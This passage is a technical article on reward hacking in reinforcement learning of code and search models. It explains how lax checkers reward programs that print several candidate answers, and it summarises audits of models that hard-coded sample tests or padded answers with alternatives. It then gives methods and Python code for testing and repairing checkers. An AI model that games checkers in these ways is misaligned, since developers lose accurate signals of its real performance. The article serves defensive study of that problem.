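| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

A wrong program gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group to pass, which is most likely on hard problems. If every other program in the group also passes, its advantage is zero. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr.GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation. With two successes in eight, the advantage is 0.75 for programs that pass and −0.25 for those that fail. Dr.GRPO reduces the extra weight on rare successes, but correct programs and wrongly accepted ones still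 get the same advantage.

Many training methods also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a known result about the best policy under such a penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. If the starting model writes a clean solution 20 times as often as the same solution with a debug line, and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 20 to 1.

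The result is very different when most honest attempts fail. Take β = 0.1 and a hard problem on which the starting model writes:

- a correct program in 0.01% of rollouts;
- a wrong program whose surplus output passes in 0.1%;
- a failing program in the remaining 99.89%.

A reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At the optimum, about 87% of rollouts are surplus programs, 9% are correct programs and 4% are failing ones. Surplus programs are ten times as common as correct ones, as they were at the start, but together they have replaced nearly all the failing programs.

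Training may not reach this optimum, and Wu and colleagues trained without the penalty. The formula also treats each problem separately, while training on one problem affects a model's behavior on others. *Wrong the Same Way* finds that this effect can suppress as well as amplify reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing the intended task. If a policy prints several answers, success on yes-or-no problems might spread the habit to other problems, or failure on problems with a sound checker might discourage it everywhere.

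### What has to happen first

Training can make surplus output more common only if the policy produces it at least once, the checker accepts it, and it scores higher than the honest attempts it is compared with.

The main obstacle may be producing surplus output. If one rollout in a thousand prints several answers, a group of eight has about a 0.8% chance of containing such a rollout, which still gives about 80 groups in a run of 10,000. The chance rises to 1.6% for groups of 16 and 6.2% for groups of 64. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports a consistent result from 325 training runs on LeetCode tasks with two loopholes in the reward. More rollouts per problem made hacks reach half of all rollouts sooner.

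Deng and colleagues also found that a model which hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. It is therefore risky to dismiss surplus output because a model rarely prints it before training.

A model can go a long time without using an available loophole. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Some exploits only required adding a particular string as a comment, and the problem descriptions contained hints. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution,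 with bugs that weak tests had missed.

The result may depend on the model family. EleutherAI also fine-tuned four models from the Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. Without a request to hack, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

An exploit is much easier to find when it is already among the options. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran simple search programs on fixed pools of ready-made responses to arithmetic problems, without training a language model. One of the faulty checkers took the first number anywhere in a response as the answer. In 94 of 100 trials, random search needed at most two tries to find a wrong response that passed. In a longer search that kept and altered high-scoring responses, the average reward reached 0.967, while a stricter checker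 accepted only 15.4% of the responses. These experiments show how quickly selection concentrates on a known fault, but not how often a model would write such a response unprompted.

How guessing compares with honest attempts also varies by problem. In the independent version of the three-candidate example, the guessing program passes ten tests 0.6% of the time. Training will mostly favour honest attempts if they pass 5% of the time, but if they never pass, each rare success by guessing gets the full advantage of 2.65. On yes-or-no problems under an any-match rule, printing both words always passes, so it beats honest attempts whenever any of them fail.

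A checker's average acceptance rate for wrong programs can hide a type of wrong program that always passes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Rad and colleagues that training with a noisy checker still produces the right policy if the checker accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones. A checker that accepts 97% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones meets this condition. But if the 20% includes every program that prints both "YES" and "NO", a policy that switches to such programs raises its pass rate to 100%.

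Honest attempts fail most often early in training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on competitive-programming problems. The model could reliably solve only about 10% of them at the start and about 70% at the end. Surplus output that passes would therefore have the greatest advantage over honest attempts in the early stages. Reflection gave a reward only if every test passed, and screened its comparison scripts for agreement with the problem statements, giving letter case, whitespace and numerical precision as examples.

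### What audits of code models have found

Direct evidence that code-writing models print several answers to gain reward is thin. The published audits mostly describe other shortcuts.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning and inspected 700 of its rollouts, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty of them, or 8.6%, contained a hacking pattern. In 56, the program hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs. The other four printed a constant or what Wu and colleagues call a "degenerate guess", which is the category closest to surplus output. They don't mention a program that printed several candidate answers.

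Fifty-nine of the 60 programs that used the shortcuts failed all the hidden tests. The other passed, but it also contained a correct general algorithm, so the stored samples made no difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that hacking contributed almost nothing to their benchmark scores.

They count 566 of the 700 rollouts as passing, or 81%. This is hard to reconcile with their best model's score of 63.4% on the same benchmark, and the count may include programs that passed only some tests. The finding about the 60 rollouts doesn't depend on the 81% figure.

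Shortcuts that fail on the benchmark may still have earned reward in training. If a training suite includes the sample cases, a program that stores them earns part of the reward. Wu and colleagues report that, late in training, the model occasionally tried to exploit edge cases for partial credit. This fits the shortcuts they found, since storing a sample or printing a constant can pass a few tests but rarely all of them.

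The audit has limited power to detect rare habits. If one program in a thousand printed several answers, a random sample of 700 would contain none about half the time. A habit that rare could still appear often enough to become more common during a long training run. Finding no such programs is also uninformative unless the training checker would have rewarded them. With a comparison that counts tokens, like the one in the CCFlows file, a model gains nothing by printing a surplus value.

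Another audit, *hacktrace* (2026), found similar results in 4,000 attempts at 125 problems in which programs read standard input and write standard output. The model could see example tests but not change them, and the prompt didn't suggest hard-coding. All 37 shortcuts came from 10 of the problems. In 28 of the shortcuts, the program treated particular inputs as special cases, and in the other nine it had stored outputs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking on programming problems, gives as examples hard-coding the tests, reading the file that contains them and editing the testing files.

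Unlike these shortcuts, printing several answers doesn't require access to any test cases or to the testing files, so it may become more attractive when developers hide the tests. But it works only if the checker searches the output for a correct answer, which the comparisons in common use rarely do deliberately. Another possible reason it is rare is that models learn from programs written by people, who have little reason to print a list of guesses.

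### Multiple answers outside programming

Question-answering models have shown the behaviour more clearly. *MaskSearch* (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search tool and rewarded them for the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in their answers. The models learned to add a lot of irrelevant text. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the models then listed alternatives within the limit. Using another model as a judge to set the reward gave scores 34.71 and 19.48 points higher than the other two rewards.

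*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports similar behavior in preliminary experiments, where the policy wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. The reward was "exact match", which would normally reject any added text, so the check presumably searched for the reference answer inside the policy's answer. The researchers replaced it with the F1 score, which combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference.

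F1 weakens the incentive to hedge but doesn't always remove it. Suppose the three candidates from the earlier example are single words. If a model gives k of them and one is right, its F1 score is 2 / (k + 1). The average scores are:

- one candidate: 0.3 × 1 = 0.30;
- two candidates: 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.33;
- three candidates: 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30.

Giving two answers is therefore slightly better than giving one. *GRASP* (2026), another system for training search models, adds a "spam guard" to its F1 reward. The guard caps the answer score at 0.25 if a response contains more than ten opening or closing answer tags. It is a precaution, and *GRASP* does not report how often the policy triggered it.

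Reflection combined two defences when it trained Beam on web searches. An answer that didn't match the reference exactly scored 0 if it was longer than both 150 characters and 4.5 times the length of the reference. This limit was meant to discourage answers that "hedged or offered multiple alternatives". Three short names fit within 150 characters, so a judge model then had to reject the remaining hedged answers.

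This evidence makes the same behaviour plausible in code, but a search model can do it more easily. It can add a second name directly to its answer, while a code-writing model has to write a program that computes a second candidate for inputs the model can't see. The difference is smallest on yes-or-no problems, where the program only needs to print two fixed words.

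## Testing and repairing a checker

Developers can look for these faults before training starts by altering a correct output so that it breaks a rule of the problem, then seeing whether the checker still accepts it. *Special Judge / Output Protocol Workflow*, a set of notes on contest problems, recommends doing this by hand with one tiny invalid output before running larger tests.

### Altering a correct output

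Piskoviste illustrates custom checkers with a task that has many right answers. Given N and K, a program must print N positive integers whose sum is K. If N is 3 and K is 12, "3 4 5" is correct. The table alters this output in nine ways, assuming that line breaks don't matter in this problem.

| Alteration | Output | Right verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a token | "3 4 5 8" | reject | trailing output goes unread |
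| Append a token on a new line | "3 4 5", then "8" | reject | the checker reads only the first line |
| Repeat the whole answer | "3 4 5", then "3 4 5" | reject | the checker stops after one answer or ignores repetition |
| Put a wrong candidate first | "1 1 1", then "3 4 5" | reject | any-match or last-match rule |
| Put a wrong candidate last | "3 4 5", then "1 1 1" | reject | first-match or any-match rule |
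| Cut the last token | "3 4" | reject | no check for missing tokens |
| Join letters to a number | "3 4 5abc" | reject | the checker converts only the front of a token |
| Print nothing | empty | reject | a loop that never runs counts as success |
| Add blank lines | "3 4 5" and two blank lines | accept | the checker is too strict about whitespace |

Testing letter case requires a problem whose answer contains letters and whose statement says which case it allows. The number of blank lines also matters, because ICPC accepts extra whitespace "within reason" but treats a gigabyte of blanks as a wrong answer.

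A crash must not count as a rejection, or a checker that crashes on every altered output will appear to reject them all. Piskoviste advises against one of its own checker interfaces because it uses exit code 1 to mean a wrong answer, and a Python program also exits with code 1 after any unhandled error.

An altered output can still be valid. In this task, "5 4 3" and "3 4 5" are both correct. If the task were to print any positive integers that sum to at least 12, "3 4 5 8" and the repeated answer would also be correct. The expected verdict therefore has to come from the problem statement. For a problem with many valid answers, the safest alterations break a rule that every answer must follow, such as the rule that every token must be an integer.

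An altered output that breaks two rules at once can hide a fault in the checker. "3 4 5 8" has the wrong count and the wrong sum, so a checker that adds up every number without counting them will still reject it. The same checker will accept "2 2 3 5", which has the wrong count but the right sum, and this reveals the missing count check.

### What contest tools test automatically

ICPC's *Judging Guidelines* (2026) lists writing an "output verifier", or checker, as one of the steps in preparing a problem, although the default one is often suitable. Several tools help authors test the checkers they write.

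Problemtools is the reference validation tool for Kattis' format, according to ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification*. Both problem authors and Kattis' servers run it, as Andersson, Gilabert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Managing Code Evolution*, a thesis on updating Kattis' software. Its main program, verifyproblem, runs all the example submissions that come with a problem, including those meant to fail, and compares each result with the expected one.

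Verifyproblem also gives the checker a few junk files, such as an empty file, random bytes and random printable text, in place of a submission's output. It warns the author if the checker accepts one of these on every test case. This exposes a checker that accepts anything, but it normally misses a prefix-only checker because random text almost never begins with the right answer.

An author can close this gap by writing a program that solves the problem and then prints one extra number. If the author puts the program in the directory for wrong-answer submissions, Kattis' format requires it to fail at least one test. A prefix-only checker will accept it on every test, and verifyproblem will report the mismatch.

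The format's invalid-output cases test the checker more directly because they need no program. In each case, the checker must reject the invalid output and accept a reference answer, so a checker that rejects everything fails. BAPCtools, which ICPC lists as a development tool for the format, runs these cases and can also generate generic invalid outputs from a problem's first few samples.

In Polygon, the system used to prepare Codeforces problems, the problem's author writes each checker test by hand. A test consists of an input, an output, a reference answer and the expected verdict. *Weird naming limitations for checkers in Polygon* (ATSTNG, 2021) describes a custom checker that returned "fail" on all of its tests. Replacing its code with wcmp didn't help, nor did replacing it with a single line that accepts everything. The title suggests that the cause was a restriction on names. The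 one-line checker is a useful control because it should pass every test that expects acceptance and fail all the others, and if it doesn't, the fault is in the setup.

Pisek, the tool that Piskoviste documents, can generate many randomly mutated copies of the sample outputs and run a custom checker on them, which often crashes checkers that parse carelessly (Mareš and Skýpala, *Pisek*, 2025). But a random change may produce another right answer, so these outputs don't come with an expected verdict. A search for crashes would miss a checker that accepts "3 4 5 8" without crashing.

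Authors should keep their altered outputs and rerun the checker on them whenever it changes. MikeMirzayanov set up similar tests for testlib itself. One of them runs wcmp and fcmp on a series of files after every code change, and the whole suite runs in 33 combinations of operating system, compiler and other settings.

### Repairing a checker

The following Python checker for the task of printing N integers that sum to K has several faults. `inp` is the test input and `out` is the submission's output.

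```python
def check(inp, out):
    n, k = map(int, inp.split())
    numbers = [int(token) for token in out.split()[:n]]
    return sum(numbers) == k
```

The slice `[:n]` discards everything after the first N tokens. The repaired version examines the whole output before it adds anything up:

```python
import re

def check(inp, out):
    n, k = map(int, inp.split())
    tokens = out.split()
    if len(tokens) != n:
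        return False
    for token in tokens:
        if not re.fullmatch("[1-9][0-9]*", token):
            return False
        if len(token) > len(str(k)) or int(token) > k:
            return False
    return sum(map(int, tokens)) == k
```

It works in four steps:

1. It splits the complete output into tokens.
2. It requires exactly N tokens, which catches both missing and surplus ones.
3. It requires each token to be a whole number from 1 to K, written in ordinary digits.
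4. It compares the sum with K.

Step 3 uses a pattern because Python's `int` also accepts "+3", "03" and even "1_0", which it converts to 10. The pattern needs `re.fullmatch` because `re.match` tests only the beginning of a token, so it would let "5a" through and `int` would crash. The length test comes before the conversion because current versions of Python raise an error by default when converting a string of more than 4,300 digits.

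The table shows both versions on the input "3 12".

| Output | Right verdict | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 4 5" | accept | accepts | accepts |
| "5 4 3" | accept | accepts | accepts |
| "3 4 5" and two blank lines | accept | accepts | accepts |
| "3 4 5 8" | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
| "3 4 5", then "3 4 5" | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
| "3 4 5", then "1 1 1" | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
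| "1 1 1", then "3 4 5" | reject | rejects | rejects |
| "3 4" | reject | rejects | rejects |
| "12" | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
| "-3 10 5" | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
| "1_0 1 1" | reject | **accepts** | rejects |
| "3 4 5abc" | reject | **crashes** | rejects |
| empty | reject | rejects | rejects |

If an output begins with its own length m, as in the hospital problem, the checker should require `len(tokens) == m + 1` after its range check on m.

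### Wrong answers in the right format

An end-of-output check alone would have fixed only three of the six false acceptances in the table. The old checker would still accept "12", "-3 10 5" and "1_0 1 1", because nothing follows the part it reads.

Piskoviste publishes two Python checkers for this task. Both reject a number on a second line and contain a comment warning authors to check all constraints, but neither compares the number of integers with N. A program that reads K and prints it back therefore gets full marks on every test. The checkers also award half marks for any sum of at least K/2, with no upper limit, so "3 4 5 8" earns half marks. One of them also wrongly rejects a correct answer followed by a blank line.

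Wrong answers of this kind call for alterations that keep the format and change the content. *Special Judge / Output Protocol Workflow* suggests three:

- the correct format with wrong values;
- legal values that form an illegal sequence of moves;
- a duplicated item in what should be a set or permutation.

Suppose a problem asks for the numbers 1 to 4 in some order, and the checker tests the count, the range and the sum. The output "1 1 4 4" has four numbers between 1 and 4 that add up to 10, so it passes. Comparing `sorted(numbers)` with `[1, 2, 3, 4]` fixes this.

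Values just outside the permitted range are also worth trying. Zlobober warns that a C++ checker will crash if it uses an unchecked number from the output as a position in a list. In Python, the same mistake can make the checker accept a wrong answer, because position −1 means the last item. A checker that looks up town v with `hospital[v - 1]` will treat an output of 0 as the last town and accept it if that town has a hospital.

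For problems that ask for the best possible answer, Zlobober recommends using the same function to read the submission's output and the reference. The function checks every rule and returns the answer's value, so the checker also tests the reference. If the submission's answer is valid and better than the reference, the verdict should be "fail". A checker that only tests whether the two values are equal would mark the better answer wrong.

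Programs known to be wrong are another source of well-formed wrong outputs. For the sum-to-K task, the author could add one program that prints K and another that prints N − 1 integers summing to K.

### Measuring the fault across a dataset

For a dataset with thousands of checkers, a script can generate most of the alterations. In the function below, `good` is a correct output without surrounding whitespace, and `wrong` is an output that has the right format but fails the same test.

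```python
def altered_outputs(good, wrong):
    last = good.split()[-1]
    return {
        "surplus token": good + " 8",
        "surplus line": good + "\n8",
        "repeated answer": good + "\n" + good,
        "wrong candidate first": wrong + "\n" + good,
        "wrong candidate last": good + "\n" + wrong,
        "last token missing": good[:-len(last)],
        "letters at the end": good + "abc",
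    }
```

A developer can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose 300 problems at random.
2. For each problem, take one test and the output of a submission known to be correct, and confirm that the checker accepts it.
3. Run the checker on the altered outputs.
4. Read the problem statement for every altered output that the checker accepted, and discard those that are valid answers.
5. Count the rest as false acceptances, separately for each alteration.

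Without separate counts, if every checker accepts a surplus line and rejects the other six alterations, the average false acceptance rate is only 14%.

If none of 300 independent altered outputs passes, the 95% upper bound on the true false-acceptance rate is about 1%. With a true rate p, the chance of seeing no false acceptances is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.01. In a dataset the size of CodeContests+, with 11,690 problems, 1% is about 117 faulty checkers. If three of the 300 pass, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

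The calculation requires independent outputs, so each alteration should be applied to only one output per problem. Three hundred altered outputs for the same problem all test the same checker. If a dataset uses one shared comparison function, a handful of outputs will show how that function treats a surplus token on every problem. Running a checker takes little compute, so developers can also test every problem instead of sampling. People then only need to read the cases that the checker accepted.

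To measure false rejections, the developer runs the checker on the outputs of known correct submissions and counts those it rejects. Using stored outputs prevents time limits and compiler differences from affecting the result. The submissions should come from several programming languages, because output formatting differs between them. Mareš and Skýpala list formatting problems including tabs in place of spaces, missing final line breaks and an invisible byte-order mark that Windows programs tend to put at the start of a text file. They note that some of these problems are unknown in major contests, where most people use C++.

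The repaired checker above would reject "3 4 5" if a byte-order mark preceded it, because Python's `split` doesn't remove the mark, so the first token wouldn't match the pattern. Pisek avoids this by normalising character encoding and line endings before the checker runs. In Python, decoding the output as `utf-8-sig` removes the mark.

### Rescoring a training run

If a faulty checker has already scored a training run, the developer can run the repaired checker on the stored outputs and examine the verdicts that change. There can be many outputs to recheck. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam, although only some were programs for contest problems.

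If the repair only makes the checker stricter, rejected outputs stay rejected, so only the accepted ones need rescoring. A random sample of these from each stage of training is enough for a first estimate. If 0.1% of accepted rollouts are wrong, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten wrong ones.

The developer should run the old checker on the same outputs as a control. If its verdicts differ from the recorded ones, something other than the repair has changed, such as the test data. If the pipeline didn't store outputs, the developer has to run the programs again, and some may then time out or behave differently.

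Under GRPO, changing one verdict changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. If two of eight rollouts passed and one of those two printed an extra answer, rescoring raises the correct program's advantage from 1.73 to 2.65 and lowers the other's from 1.73 to −0.38.

Someone then has to read a sample of the programs whose verdicts changed. Some will have solved the problem but also printed debug text, while others will have printed several candidates or the same long output for every test. A few may be correct programs that the repaired checker wrongly rejects. Cutting each output to the length of the reference doesn't separate these cases, because the program that always prints a thousand primes would pass too.

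The share of changed verdicts at each stage of training is more informative than the total. If the share stays low and most of the changes come from debug text, the developer can probably continue from the current model with the repaired checker. If it rises, the policy has been learning to print surplus output, and rescoring the old rollouts doesn't reverse what it learned.

Further training with the repaired checker may not undo a model's habit of printing both answers. If all eight rollouts for a yes-or-no problem print both "YES" and "NO", the repaired checker gives all eight a 0, so the model gets no signal to stop. It is then safer to go back to a copy of the model saved before the habit spread.
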